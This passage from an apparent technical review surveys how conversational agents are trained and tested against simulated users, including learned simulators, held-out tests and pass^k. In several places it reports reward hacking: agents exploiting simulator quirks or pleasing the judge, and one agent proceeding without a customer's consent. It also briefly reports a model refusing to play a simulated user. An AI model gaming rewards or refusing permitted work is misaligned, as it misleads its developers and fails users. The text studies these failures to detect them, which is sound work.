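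Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that practice with a human model helped only because the model moved more erratically than a self-play partner and so exposed agents to more situations. One reason was that training in a population should also have added variety, yet agents trained that way had the same problem with human partners.

### Many personas, one model

A developer could instead give the simulator hundreds of personas. A persona changes the text that the model reads before it writes, but the same weights still produce every message. Roughly speaking,

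behaviour = the model's habits + the effect of the persona

A prompt to simulate a hurried nurse might make the user's messages shorter and add complaints. If the prompt doesn't specify when she reveals her order number or how she reacts to a wrong answer, the model defaults to its usual behavior, as it does when simulating a retired teacher or a student.

Reinforcement learning may even favour tactics that exploit habits shared by all the simulated users. Suppose an agent trains with five personas played by one model. A way of speaking that works only with one persona, such as a nurse, can earn a reward in a fifth of the conversations, whereas a phrase that makes the underlying model volunteer information can earn one in all of them, so training strengthens that phrase more often. Adding personas would make the agent less dependent on any one persona, but not on the underlying model.

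The instructions given to simulated users can also introduce new artefacts. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) cites a project called RealUserSim, which found that hand-written instructions make simulated users exaggerate, in ways that depend on the model playing them. The persona prompt that Zhou and colleagues tried on GPT-5-mini had a similar flaw.

*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem with simulators trained on labels added after a conversation has ended. For example, a label might describe a customer as frustrated because the agent made three mistakes. A simulator trained on such labels can learn to act frustrated from the start, however well the agent behaves. An agent trained with that simulator could not learn that avoiding mistakes keeps customers calm. Tennenholtz and colleagues found that a single instruction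 for the whole conversation distorted the simulated users' behaviour and made it less varied. They recommend labels that use only information available beforehand, or instructions that change from turn to turn.

Personas can still be useful practice, and PPol's personas probably helped prepare its agent for confused users. But that doesn't show that personas prevent overfitting to the model that plays them.

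### Several simulator models

Using different models to simulate users in different conversations addresses the weakness that remains with personas. If only one model volunteers information in response to a certain phrase, the agent gets less reward on average for using that phrase. Zeng and colleagues recommend this as future work, so their experiment isn't direct evidence that it works.

The models also have to differ in the right ways. Phan and colleagues had three frontier models play τ-bench customers with a fixed agent running on GPT-5.5. The agent succeeded in 82.4 to 84.4% of conversations, compared with 63.6% for real users. An agent could therefore do equally well with all three models by relying on cooperation that people don't offer. (The gap may be smaller than it looks. The human figure is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues reported for an agent running on GPT-5.2, so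 part of the difference might come from using a newer agent.)

Work on Overcooked after 2019 also suggests that the number of partners matters less than how they differ. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained with a population of AI partners, a method called FCP. When a person started making tomato soup, the agent added onions, which made the soup worthless. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents in one of the original kitchens. Only the agent trained to handle several distinct ways of coordinating scored higher than an expert human partner. The margin was barely significant (p = 0.045), but the result supports choosing training partners that coordinate in different ways.

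Williams and colleagues found that their agent learned to recognise a small group of users from clues in the text and treat them differently. An agent that trains with a mixture of three simulators might likewise learn to recognise each one by its style and use a separate set of tricks for each. Its average score would rise even though it had learned no skill that works on a fourth. This is speculation, but a developer can check for it by leaving one simulator out of training and testing the agent on it.

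### Stopping before the decline

If success with a held-out simulator rises and then falls, the developer can keep the version from the peak. This is early stopping, which machine-learning engineers have long used against other kinds of overfitting. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, it would have meant keeping the retail agent from around steps 600 to 700. They didn't test early stopping, and their description of the curves doesn't show whether that version was as good as the best one trained at the higher temperature.

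Early stopping limits overfitting but doesn't teach the agent anything new. At peak performance, an agent may already have some bad habits that the benefits of training still outweigh. Early stopping also protects only against artefacts of the training simulator that the held-out simulator doesn't share.

Once a developer has used the held-out simulator to choose the best version of an agent, it is no longer an independent test of that version. Suppose a developer saves 20 versions that all have a true success rate of 60%, and tests each in 100 conversations. Each score has a standard error of about 4.9 points, and the best of the 20 would score about 69% on average through luck alone. A fair estimate requires new conversations, ideally with a third simulator, because the developer chose the version for its success with the held-out one.

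### Keeping the simulator close to real conversations

The simulator's mistakes can also grow as the agent learns. Suh and colleagues explain that a simulator trained on human messages is most reliable in conversations like those in its training data. As the agent changes, it takes conversations in new directions, where the simulator is less reliable. Each odd reply then becomes part of the history the simulator uses to write the next one.

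Suh and colleagues propose starting each practice conversation from the first part of a real one, then letting the simulator continue for only a few turns. Errors have less time to build up, but the agent has fewer chances to learn from the later consequences of its actions. In the Rossi task, for example, a short practice conversation that stopped after the keyboard exchange would never reach the error that shows why the agent should have asked about other items. They leave this approach for future work, so its benefit is still untested in their setting.

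Another option is to train the simulator alongside the agent. *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020), a survey, describes a method that first trains both on recorded dialogues and then improves both through reinforcement learning. This helps the simulator keep up with the agent, but two models that learn together can develop signals that only they understand. Carroll and colleagues give an example from the card game Hanabi, in which AI players learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, which no human partner would immediately understand. A customer-service agent and its simulator could similarly learn to treat some unrelated phrase as a request for the order number.

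Carroll and colleagues suggest collecting new data from people playing with the current agent, then retraining the human model on it. The new data would show how people respond to the agent's latest behavior, including any that works only on the old model. Researchers would have to recruit people again each time the agent changed substantially.

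## Training against simulators learned from human conversations

In the Overcooked experiments, agents coordinated better with people after practising with a model that imitated human players. Conversational agents can practise similarly with a simulated user trained on messages that people wrote to AI systems. Developers hope that such a simulator will have fewer artefacts than a role-played one, and so teach fewer bad habits.

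### Turning chat logs into a simulated user

Suh and colleagues built a learned simulator from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They kept the English ones and removed duplicates, along with conversations that opened with text many users had copied and pasted. This left 301,396 of the original 837,989. Another language model then read each conversation and wrote a short summary of the user's goal. Finally, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, to predict what the person wrote. Training minimises

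loss = −Σ_k log p(u_k | z, everything before u_k)

where z is the goal and u_k runs over the tokens that the user wrote. The assistant's replies are part of "everything before" but don't count toward the loss, so the mask is the reverse of the one for training an agent. A special marker at the end of each conversation teaches the simulator when to leave.

This method can capture how people abandon a conversation. In one of the training conversations, someone wanted to turn a website into a PDF. The assistant listed the steps, the person asked if it could do the job itself, and the assistant apologised that it couldn't. The person left without replying. A role-played user would probably have thanked the assistant or suggested an alternative, as GPT-4o often did when it played customers for Zhou and colleagues.

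The logs also limit what the simulator can learn. They end in May 2024, so nobody in them asks about products launched since then, and everybody is talking to an older assistant. People may make different requests of newer assistants and tolerate different mistakes. The version of WildChat that Suh and colleagues used leaves out toxic conversations, so an agent will rarely meet a truly abusive user. Other rare behaviours appear in training only about as often as they do in the logs, which may be too seldom for an agent to learn to handle them.

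The goal summaries may cause a subtler problem. The model that wrote them had read how each conversation ended, so a simulator could learn to act on details that the real user thought of only later. Tennenholtz and colleagues found a similar problem with labels added after a conversation.

Customer service is even harder for a learned simulator. A τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions, but this simulator was trained only on open-ended chats with short goals. Suh and colleagues expect it to struggle with long instructions. UserLM-8B, which was made in much the same way, seems to have struggled with them in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

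### Four training partners for one assistant

Suh and colleagues then compared this simulator with three role-played ones, all based on the same Qwen model. The first role-played user had a prompt and a goal. The second also opened with a real person's first message, as the learned simulator did. The third had all of this and a random persona, such as an impatient user. The researchers trained a separate copy of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant against each simulator, with the same judges, reward and algorithm. The assistants had no tools, and conversations lasted at most five exchanges.

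The first test was WildBench, which contains 1,024 real WildChat conversations that weren't used in training. The assistant writes the next reply, and three judge models, also not used in training, check it against about 11 requirements specific to that conversation. An assistant wins a comparison if its reply meets more requirements than the other assistant's.

| Training partner | Requirements met (%) | Wins against the untrained assistant (%) |
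|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | – |
| Role-played user | 53.6 | 55.4 |
| Role-played user, real first message | 56.6 | 59.9 |
| Role-played user, real first message and persona | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| Learned simulator | 61.5 | 68.4 |

Of the three changes to the role-played user, real first messages added 3 points, personas added about 1, and replacing the persona prompts with the learned simulator added another 3.8. The assistant trained with personas won 51.0% of direct comparisons against the one trained without them, which is well within the 2.8-point margin of error around an even split. The assistant trained with the learned simulator won 58.5% of its direct comparisons.

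The learned simulator's advantage depended on the task. The assistant trained with it met more of the requirements than the one trained with the basic role-played user, by 12.9 points in creative writing and 10.2 points in editing. There was no reliable difference in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that those tasks depend much more on solving the problem than on dealing with the user.

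Suh and colleagues also tried larger simulators. Assistants trained with learned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7, 61.5 and 64.8% of the requirements. When newer Qwen3 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters played the personas instead, the figures were 57.5 and 59.2%. The paper's conclusion that size helps learned simulators but not role-played ones is too strong, because the assistant trained with the larger role-player beat the one trained with the smaller in 53.3% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. However, the assistant trained with the larger role-player lost 57.4% of comparisons with the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter learned simulator.

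### Swapping the simulators

The next test paired every assistant with every simulator. It also included a second learned simulator, built from later WildChat conversations (mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini), that no assistant had been trained against. The table gives judge scores out of 100. Scores aren't comparable across rows, because some users are easier to please.

| Tested with | Untrained | Trained with role-played user | With real first message | With persona | With learned simulator |
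|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real first message | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Persona | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Learned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second learned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the basic role-played user gained 20 points when tested with that user but only 11.9 with the second learned simulator, so it overfit by 8.1 points on the previous section's measure. The assistant trained with the learned simulator gained 21.6 points with that simulator, 21.7 with the second learned simulator and 20.2 with the basic role-played user. Personas helped more here than on WildBench, adding about 2 points with both learned simulators.

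When the learned simulator played the user, both assistants did worse as the conversation went on, but the one trained with real first messages and role-played replies declined faster than the one trained with the learned simulator. With a role-played user, the gap between them stayed about the same throughout the conversation.

The same judges supplied the training reward and scored the test, so the test doesn't rule out that the assistants learned to produce whatever those judges score highly. The four training partners also share a base model, so the matrix can't reveal a habit of that model that they all kept after fine-tuning.

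### What 283 people preferred

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people through Prolific to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Participants chose a topic from a list, answered a few questions about it, such as who the audience was, and worked with two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns. At each turn they picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from it.

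| Comparison | Win rate (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play-trained against untrained | 50.6 | 46.5–54.9 |
| Learned-simulator-trained against untrained | 58.1 | 54.3–61.8 |
| Learned-simulator-trained against role-play-trained | 57.3 | 53.4–61.1 |

Training with the basic role-played user had no detectable effect on people's preferences. Training with the learned simulator had a modest effect, with people preferring the resulting assistant to the untrained one in 58% of comparisons. Participants described the assistant trained with the learned simulator as more personal and more aware of the conversation, though some found it long-winded. They liked how thorough the assistant trained with the role-played user was, but often called it stiff.

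Tests with held-out simulators can rank assistants in the right order and still badly exaggerate how much one has improved for people. This happened with the role-play-trained assistant in the swapping test. Its score rose by about 12 points with both learned simulators, neither of which had been used to train it or its training partner, yet people didn't prefer it to the untrained assistant.

The study doesn't show how much of the difference came from learned replies. The only role-played partner it included was the weakest one, which wrote its own first messages, while the learned simulator started from real ones. On WildBench, real first messages alone closed 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between those two conditions. An assistant trained with real first messages and personas might therefore have done better with people too. The tasks also favoured the learned simulator, which had its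 largest WildBench advantage in creative writing. Suh and colleagues chose writing because it avoids private information and needs no specialist knowledge.

### MIMESIS and its thirteen behaviours

With MIMESIS, Phan and colleagues tried to make a learned simulator more useful for training agents. It has versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and its training has three stages. The first teaches it to predict people's next messages, using 21.2 million examples from 62 collections of conversations. The second teaches it to write a thought, hidden from the agent, before each message. This stage uses 2,155 conversations from ThoughtTrace, in which people also reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply.

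The third stage is reinforcement learning on 24 simulation tasks. One of them teaches thirteen difficult behaviours in customer-support conversations:

- Changing or hiding what they want. The user judges the answer by an unstated standard, tightens the requirements after the agent makes progress, adds restrictions that rule out the proposed solution, switches to another goal, contradicts an earlier statement, or packs too many requests into one message.
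- Giving poor information. The user avoids a clarifying question, leaves something out and blames the agent for not guessing it, or states something false as fact.
- Losing patience or giving up. The user complains without saying what is wrong, belittles the agent, insists on something the agent has explained is impossible, or abandons the conversation.

A language model found these behaviours in ThoughtTrace using a list of 16 categories that Phan and colleagues had prepared. Only four of its 862 annotations fell outside that list, so the data confirmed and narrowed an existing idea of difficult users more than they produced a new one. Hidden standards were the most common behaviour, at 40.7% of the total. None of the steered traits in τ-Trait matches hidden standards, and an angry tone wouldn't reproduce them.

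A judge scores each practice conversation from 0 to 1 on four qualities, which combine into the reward

r = (2.0e + 1.5p + 1.0n + 0.5c) / 5

Here e measures whether the behaviour appears, p whether it comes at a sensible moment, n whether it sounds natural, and c whether the user stays consistent with the task. The reward is halved if the simulator announces the behaviour instead of acting it out. In a third of the practice conversations, MIMESIS is not asked for any difficult behaviour, so that it can still play an ordinary customer.

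The low weight on consistency is a concern because a user that scores 0 on it and 1 on everything else still gets a reward of 0.9, even if it has made the task impossible. Average consistency hardly changed during training, but Phan and colleagues give an example of how MIMESIS can go too far. A customer who is reluctant to share personal information wants to replace a lamp with a cheaper one. The real participant asked why the agent needed a name and zip code, then gave them. The 4-billion-parameter simulator hesitated and then cooperated. The larger one refused to identify itself and finally asked for a transfer, so the agent could not authenticate it or change the order.

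On average, the larger simulator was still much closer than GPT-5.5 to people in how hard it was to serve. On τ-bench, its calibration error was 0.069, compared with 0.188 for GPT-5.5 and 0.081 between groups of people. Sounding like people is evidently a separate problem from matching their success rates. The simulator's communication style scored only 51.8 out of 100, below GPT-5.5's 55.2, and on another benchmark a judge could still tell its conversations from human ones about 89% of the time.

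### Agents trained with MIMESIS

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in five of the eight gyms from *UserRL*, once with GPT-5.5 as the user and once with the larger MIMESIS. They tested the agents in all eight gyms with nine other models as the user: five general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and four simulators from other projects. The table shows scores averaged over all nine. Scores in the intention gym can exceed 100. The last row weights each gym by its number of tasks.

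| Gym | Untrained | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | MIMESIS and coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 6.4 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| Turtle | 18.2 | 26.8 | 26.8 | 31.3 |
| Function | 1.0 | 6.3 | 20.5 | 17.0 |
| Tau | 2.4 | 14.1 | 15.6 | 14.3 |
| Persuade | 39.2 | 30.8 | 38.8 | 40.0 |
| Intention (not in training) | 174.6 | 164.9 | 192.9 | 185.0 |
| Telepathy (not in training) | 39.0 | 56.9 | 57.5 | 61.8 |
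| Search (not in training) | 32.6 | 46.2 | 49.4 | 51.5 |
| All tasks | 18.5 | 26.1 | 29.5 | 31.1 |

The agent trained with MIMESIS had a higher overall score than the one trained with GPT-5.5 for all nine users. Nearly two thirds of its average advantage came from two small gyms. In the intention gym, where the agent has to clarify a vague request, training with GPT-5.5 made the agent worse, while training with MIMESIS made it better. One would expect this if GPT-5.5 explains itself too readily. The gain in the function gym is harder to attribute to realism, because the agent's job there is to work out a hidden rule for numbers.

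On the τ-bench customer service tasks, the agent trained with MIMESIS scored only 1.4 points higher on average, a difference of two to three of the 165 tasks. It did better with five of the nine simulated users, equally well with two and worse with two. These tasks also came from the gyms it was trained in. The persuasion results include a score of zero for every agent paired with Claude Opus 5, which refused to play the user.

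The last column adds a coaching method that uses the simulator's private thoughts. After a conversation, a coach model reads what the simulated user thought and said next, and writes a short note on how the agent could have replied better. A copy of the agent that can see the note then rates each token of the original reply. The training gives that token the weight

g = σ(5 × [log p(token with the note) − log p(token without it)])

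where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the note doubles a token's probability, the weight is 0.97. If the note makes no difference, it is 0.5, and if it halves the probability, 0.03. The agent thus learns more from the parts of its reply that still look good in hindsight. Coaching raised the overall score with all nine users, but the travel gym accounts for the whole average gain, and the score on τ-bench tasks fell. The thoughts also come from a model, so a coach could pass on the simulator's mistakes about what people want.

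All nine test users were language models, so these results don't show that agents trained with MIMESIS serve people better. Given Suh and colleagues' results with their role-play-trained assistant, this limitation matters more than the number of simulators in the test.

### A simulated user that gives its own ratings

A learned simulator can also replace the judge. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators to rate each assistant reply from 1 to 5 before writing the user's next message. WildChat contains no such ratings, so Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed them from the conversations, along with the user's private thoughts and whether the user was criticising the assistant, praising it or doing neither. The simulators learned from these guesses. Gemini labelled 14% of users' replies as criticism and about 1% as praise.

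Naous and colleagues compared the simulators' ratings with those that real people gave in 909 conversations about mathematics and document writing. The learned simulators' ratings had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.40 with people's, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted models of the same sizes. A correlation of 1 would mean that a simulator ranked the conversations exactly as people did. The gap shrank as the models grew, and it wasn't statistically significant for the largest models.

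They then used simulators with 4 billion parameters to train a small assistant without tools. The table shows how many WildBench requirements it met. "Flipped logs" means a simulator that learned to write messages but not ratings.

| Simulated user | Source of reward | Requirements met (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 28.8 |
| Role-played | Separate judge | 39.8 |
| Role-played | The simulated user | 40.5 |
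| Flipped logs | Separate judge | 40.6 |
| Learned, with ratings | Separate judge | 41.1 |
| Learned, with ratings | The simulated user | 41.4 |

Using the simulator's own ratings cut the computation for a training run by more than half without worsening the result. This is useful in practice because much of Suh and colleagues' computing went to judges. But the simulator's realism made little difference here. Training with a role-played user and a separate judge gained 11.0 points, compared with 12.7 for the best combination. The five trained assistants differ by less than 2 points, and the error estimates cover repeated sampling from each assistant but not repeated training.

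The results may differ from those of Suh and colleagues partly because every simulated user here started from a real first message. The assistants, simulators and rewards also differed, so the two experiments don't show which factor mattered. Naous and colleagues didn't ask people to compare the trained assistants. Like any rating from a simulated user, their reward would still need a database check for an agent with tools.

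### The case for plausible feedback

Tang and colleagues argue that a simulator doesn't have to reproduce the real world, as long as its feedback is reasonable and consistent. For example, if an agent asks for the weather in Seattle and a language model invents light rain and 52 °F, the agent can still learn to choose the right tool, enter the right city and date, and report the answer correctly, because none of those skills depends on the real weather. They also cite ZeroSearch, which trained search agents on simulated search results. A simulator with 7 billion parameters worked about as well as a real search engine, and one with 14 billion worked better.

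The proposed explanation for how an agent can learn from a model no better than itself is that the simulator has the user's goal, the persona and the list of tools the agent should call, while the agent sees only the conversation. A model can therefore recognise a wrong call even if it would have made the same mistake in the agent's place. In TRUSTEE, Qwen3-8B improved on all six tests when another copy of Qwen3-8B played the user, the tools and the judge.

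The argument about consistency also has some support. Hiding the persona from the simulator lowered the agent's score on multi-turn tool use from 46.4 to 43.1, and hiding the user's goal had about the same effect. A stronger model rated the simulated users 4.64 out of 5 for quality, though such a rating is a poor guide to whether people behave that way.

The best evidence for what this kind of practice teaches comes from a version of Qwen3-8B that had not yet been trained as an assistant. It learned to call tools but still failed nearly all the tasks with simulated customers. TRUSTEE raised its scores from 8.4% to 83.9% and from 4.7% to 72.5% on the two parts of the Berkeley leaderboard that test single requests. On τ²-bench, which uses simulated customers, its score rose from 4.4% to 5.3% in retail, a difference of one task, and from 1.8% to 6.1% in telecom. None of the other training methods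 compared raised its retail score above 6.2%.

### Do the two sides disagree?

The two papers mostly study different skills. Tang and colleagues mainly measure whether an agent calls the right tool with the right details. Suh and colleagues measure whether people like how an assistant works with them on a piece of writing, and their learned simulator gave no reliable advantage in mathematics or coding, where an assistant's manner matters less. An agent can learn to fill in a date as well from an invented weather report as from a real one, but it can't learn what to do when a real customer forgets the date if its simulated customers always give it.

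Role-played users can teach some conversational skills that carry over to people. The picture assistant from Pranav M R and colleagues practised with prompted users, who mainly had to answer questions, and still got better results in a trial with real people. Training with PPol's role-played customers produced a small, uncertain gain with people. So the failure of Suh and colleagues' basic role-played user doesn't show that all prompted simulators are useless for training.

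Plausible feedback isn't always enough either, because a simulator can be consistent with its goal and still be too predictable. In the LOGIGEN experiment, the simulated customer run at a low temperature was consistent, and nothing suggests that its replies were unreasonable, but the agent trained with it eventually got worse when another model played the customer.

The two sides make different predictions about customer service, where an agent needs both skills. If Tang and colleagues are right, a well-designed role-played customer should be enough to train the agent. If Suh and colleagues' result extends to agents with tools, training with a learned customer should produce an agent that people prefer. The closest comparison, between GPT-5.5 and MIMESIS on τ-bench tasks, slightly favoured the learned simulator but involved no people. None of these studies trained the same tool-using agent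 with both kinds of customer and then let people use it.

Suh and colleagues leave that experiment to future work, partly because training a good simulated customer requires recordings of people dealing with such agents. Zhou and colleagues' 495 conversations are a start, but WildChat supplied several hundred times as many. Tang and colleagues suggest using TRUSTEE for the first part of training, before an agent moves on to more expensive environments. An agent could then learn its tools with a cheap role-played customer and practise conversation later with one learned from human conversations.

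## Checking whether a gain in robustness is real

An agent nearly always scores higher with the simulated users it trained against, whether those users were role-played or learned from human conversations. A low score on a stress test before training shows that the agent has trouble with difficult users. If the agent then trains on that test and scores high, it may have learned to handle such users well, but the score would also rise if it had memorised the tasks, adapted to the model that plays the users, or learned what kinds of responses the judge scores highly.

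If the Rossi exchange is one of the training tasks, the agent may, after enough attempts, look up the thermostat before Rossi mentions it. The task would then no longer test whether the agent can find out about a second item. A developer can also fit an agent to a test without training on it, for example by using the test to choose the best saved version, as in early stopping, or by rewriting the agent's instructions until the score improves.

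### Four things to hold out

An agent can adapt to the tasks, the users' traits, the model that plays the users, and the judge or program that computes the reward. A developer can find out which of these a gain depends on by replacing one at a time and keeping the other three as they were in training.

| Replaced | Example | What it suggests if most of the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | New orders and requests in the same shop | The agent memorised answers, or routines that fit only the old tasks |
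| Traits | Sceptical customers, after practice with impatient ones | The agent learned a response to one kind of behaviour, such as apologising after an outburst |
| Simulator model | The same tasks and personas, played by another company's model | The agent relies on simulator artefacts |
| Judge | A different model, or a person, grades the same conversations | The agent learned to please the judge or exploit a gap in the check |

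The untrained agent has to take every test too, so that the developer can compare gains instead of final scores.

The judge is the easiest of the four to replace, since a second judge can grade existing transcripts. When the reward comes from a database, a person can read a sample of conversations to look for things the database doesn't record. That would have exposed the agent in *Not Every User Says It All* that learned to go ahead without the customer's "yes".

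Traits are hard to hold out of training because they overlap. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* describes the four τ-Trait users as out-of-distribution for its agent, but the search that produced its training personas started from terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity, which resemble three of the four test traits. Only incoherence had no obvious counterpart among these starting traits, and the agent solved no more tasks with incoherent users after training than before. With 40 tasks this could be chance, but it would also be expected if the agent had learned responses to particular traits.

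An agent can also pass all four tests and fail when two things change together. Suppose it has memorised the training tasks and has also learned a phrase that makes the training simulator volunteer its details. The phrase still works on new tasks with the old simulator, and the agent still remembers the answers to old tasks when the simulator is new, so it would fail only when both are new. A developer therefore needs at least six tests: one under the training conditions, one for each replacement, and one in which everything is new.

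### The higher training score and the worse agent

Suppose a developer trains two agents, A and B, against the same simulator and then tests them on new tasks with that simulator and two others. These invented figures are success rates in per cent.

| Simulator | Untrained | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 50 | 88 | 69 |
| Held out, first | 46 | 54 | 61 |
| Held out, second | 44 | 50 | 59 |

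The developer should choose B, which averages 60% to A's 52% with the two simulators not used in training. A has the higher average over all three, at 64% to 63%, only because it beats B by 19 points with the training simulator. Most of A's gain depends on that simulator. A gained 38 points with it but only 8 and 6 with the others, while B gained 19, 15 and 15. Customers will also differ from the training simulator, so the developer should leave it out of the average.

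If each figure comes from 200 independent conversations, that 8-point lead has a standard error of about 3.5 points and is probably real. With 20 conversations per figure, the standard error would be 11 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

Two held-out simulators can exaggerate a gain in the same way, as they did for Suh and colleagues' role-play-trained assistant. A simulator can also cause a low score, as when Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user in Phan and colleagues' persuasion tests.

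### Breaking simulators on purpose

Developers who rely on a held-out simulator need some way to tell whether it is any good. There are several sets of quality measures for this purpose, and Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested them by damaging simulators deliberately. (This is a different team from the one that recruited 451 people to play τ-bench customers.)

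The researchers started with recordings of real people working with AI agents on things like web apps, games and design files. For each recording, a language model wrote a profile of the person, covering their goal, requirements, manner and reasons for stopping. A simulated user with this profile then repeated the session with a new agent, beginning with the person's real first message. For each of ten faults, the researchers compared these sessions with others in which the simulator had the fault. They counted a fault as detected by a set of measures if at least one of the set's scores reliably fell.

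| Fault | What the simulated user does | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | Excuses one agent's errors and praises its work | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Grudge | Stays dissatisfied because the real person disliked the original agent | Noticed | Noticed | Noticed |
| Approval of broken work | Accepts work with errors or missing parts | Noticed | Missed | Missed |
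| Early exit | Leaves after about half as many messages as the person sent | Missed | Missed | Noticed |
| Early disclosure | States every requirement in the first two messages | Noticed | Noticed | Noticed |
| Changed goal | Steers towards a plausible but different product | Missed | Noticed | Missed |
| Lost requirements | Forgets requirements that weren't in the first message | Missed | Missed | Noticed |
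| Changed manner | Writes in a contrasting style | Noticed | Missed | Noticed |
| Debugging | Diagnoses faults and proposes fixes for the agent | Noticed | Noticed | Noticed |
| Changed language | Switches language after the first message | Noticed | Noticed | Missed |

All three sets missed favouritism, which could reverse a comparison between two agents like A and B. Approving broken work is arguably a worse fault. SimulatorArena's measures detected it only in the user's writing style, and when the researchers combined each set's measures into one score, the scores ranked the intact user above the damaged one in only 29 to 37% of pairs. A developer who used such a score to choose a simulator would tend to pick one that accepts whatever the agent claims.

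Undamaged simulators do this too. One real person had asked for a YouTube channel package with a logo and a banner. In the simulated sessions, one agent delivered both images, while another delivered only instructions for generating them elsewhere. The simulated user called both packages "perfect".

The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index did little better than guessing. Even when every conversation in the damaged group had the same fault, it ranked the intact group higher only 55 to 61% of the time for the five faults that the researchers tested this way. Human raters who saw an intact and a damaged session side by side identified the damaged one with only 56% accuracy, counting "unsure" as half right.

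Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then built their own set of measures, which detected all ten faults. The measures check whether simulated users rank agents as real users do, whether they behave like real users as a group, and whether each one keeps to the goal, requirements and manner of the person it represents. The perfect score deserves some caution because the same team chose the faults and designed the measures, and a large set of measures has more chances to detect something.

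Their results also show that one fault can hide another. The group measure scored simulated users who left early as more realistic than intact ones, because the intact simulator talked for longer than people do and leaving early brought its conversations closer to human length. The checks on each user's goal, requirements and manner did detect the early exits, but they are weak filters for single conversations. At a threshold strict enough to reject 95% of the damaged conversations, the best check kept only 10% of the intact ones.

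Finally, the researchers applied their measures to six simulators in 351 real sessions. Simulators that behaved more like real users didn't always rank agents more accurately. A simulator built to SimulatorArena's recipe put about 30 of the 36 pairs among nine agents in the same order as real users did. The simulator with the best overall score, a Claude Sonnet 5 model given a detailed profile, behaved more like real users but agreed with them on only about 26 pairs. MIMESIS matched τ²-bench's simulator on group behaviour but ranked agents worst of all six. It may have been at a disadvantage because it received only a goal and the agent's messages. One language model inferred the satisfaction of both real and simulated users, so both sets of rankings could share its biases.

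These sessions involved building things rather than changing bookings, and the researchers trained no agents. But developers can use the same method for customer service. Before trusting a held-out simulator, they can tell it to accept false reports of success and check that their quality score falls.

### The same average with different reliability

Even with sound simulators, an average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. Pass^k helps show this by measuring the chance that all k tries at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. Suppose agent C succeeds 70% of the time on every task, while agent D always succeeds on 70% of tasks and never on the rest. Both average 70%, but as k grows, C's pass^k falls while D's stays at 70%.

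| Measure | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 70% | 70% |
| pass^2 | 49% | 70% |
| pass^4 | 24% | 70% |
| pass^8 | 6% | 70% |
| At least one success in four tries | 99% | 70% |

C's figures come from multiplying 0.7 by itself, so pass^4 is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.24. D's figures never change because it gets the same result every time it repeats a task. Two tries per task are enough to see the difference. Out of 100 tasks, C would succeed once and fail once on about 42, while D would do so on none.

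A shop would usually prefer D, because it could learn which requests D can't handle and send them to a person, whereas C might fail on any request. But C succeeds at each task some of the time, so further training has successes to reinforce, while D produces none on the tasks where it most needs to improve.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ²-bench to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by average success and calls the ratio robustness. The ratio is 0.49 for C and 1 for D. But the tries all use the same simulated user, so an agent that fails with impatient customers could still score 1.

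In a stress test, testers have to calculate pass^k separately for each kind of user. An agent might always complete a task for a patient customer and never for an impatient one. With four tries each, its pass^4 is 100% with the first customer and 0% with the second. Pooling the eight tries gives a pass^4 of 1 in 70, which makes a predictable agent look erratic. *CAST* reports pass^k on τ-Trait, so readers need to know which tries each figure combines.

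C and D also differ in how precisely a test can measure them. Suppose each agent tries each of 40 tasks eight times. For C, the 320 conversations are independent, and the standard error of its average is 2.6 points. For D, the seven repeats of each task add no information, so the standard error is 7.2 points. A tester who treats all 320 conversations as independent would report 2.6 for both.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related results like these. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times the naive one. Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature to get steadier scores. If a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, a temperature of zero makes it always right on some questions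 and always wrong on the others. This hides the model's unreliability and triples the variance that repeating the questions can't remove.

### How many people a trial needs

Trials with people need many more conversations than most studies have collected. The PPol live study, in which success rose from 29.5% to 36.4%, is a useful example. To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂, each agent needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

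conversations. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For the PPol figures,

n = 7.85 × (0.208 + 0.232) / 0.00476 ≈ 725

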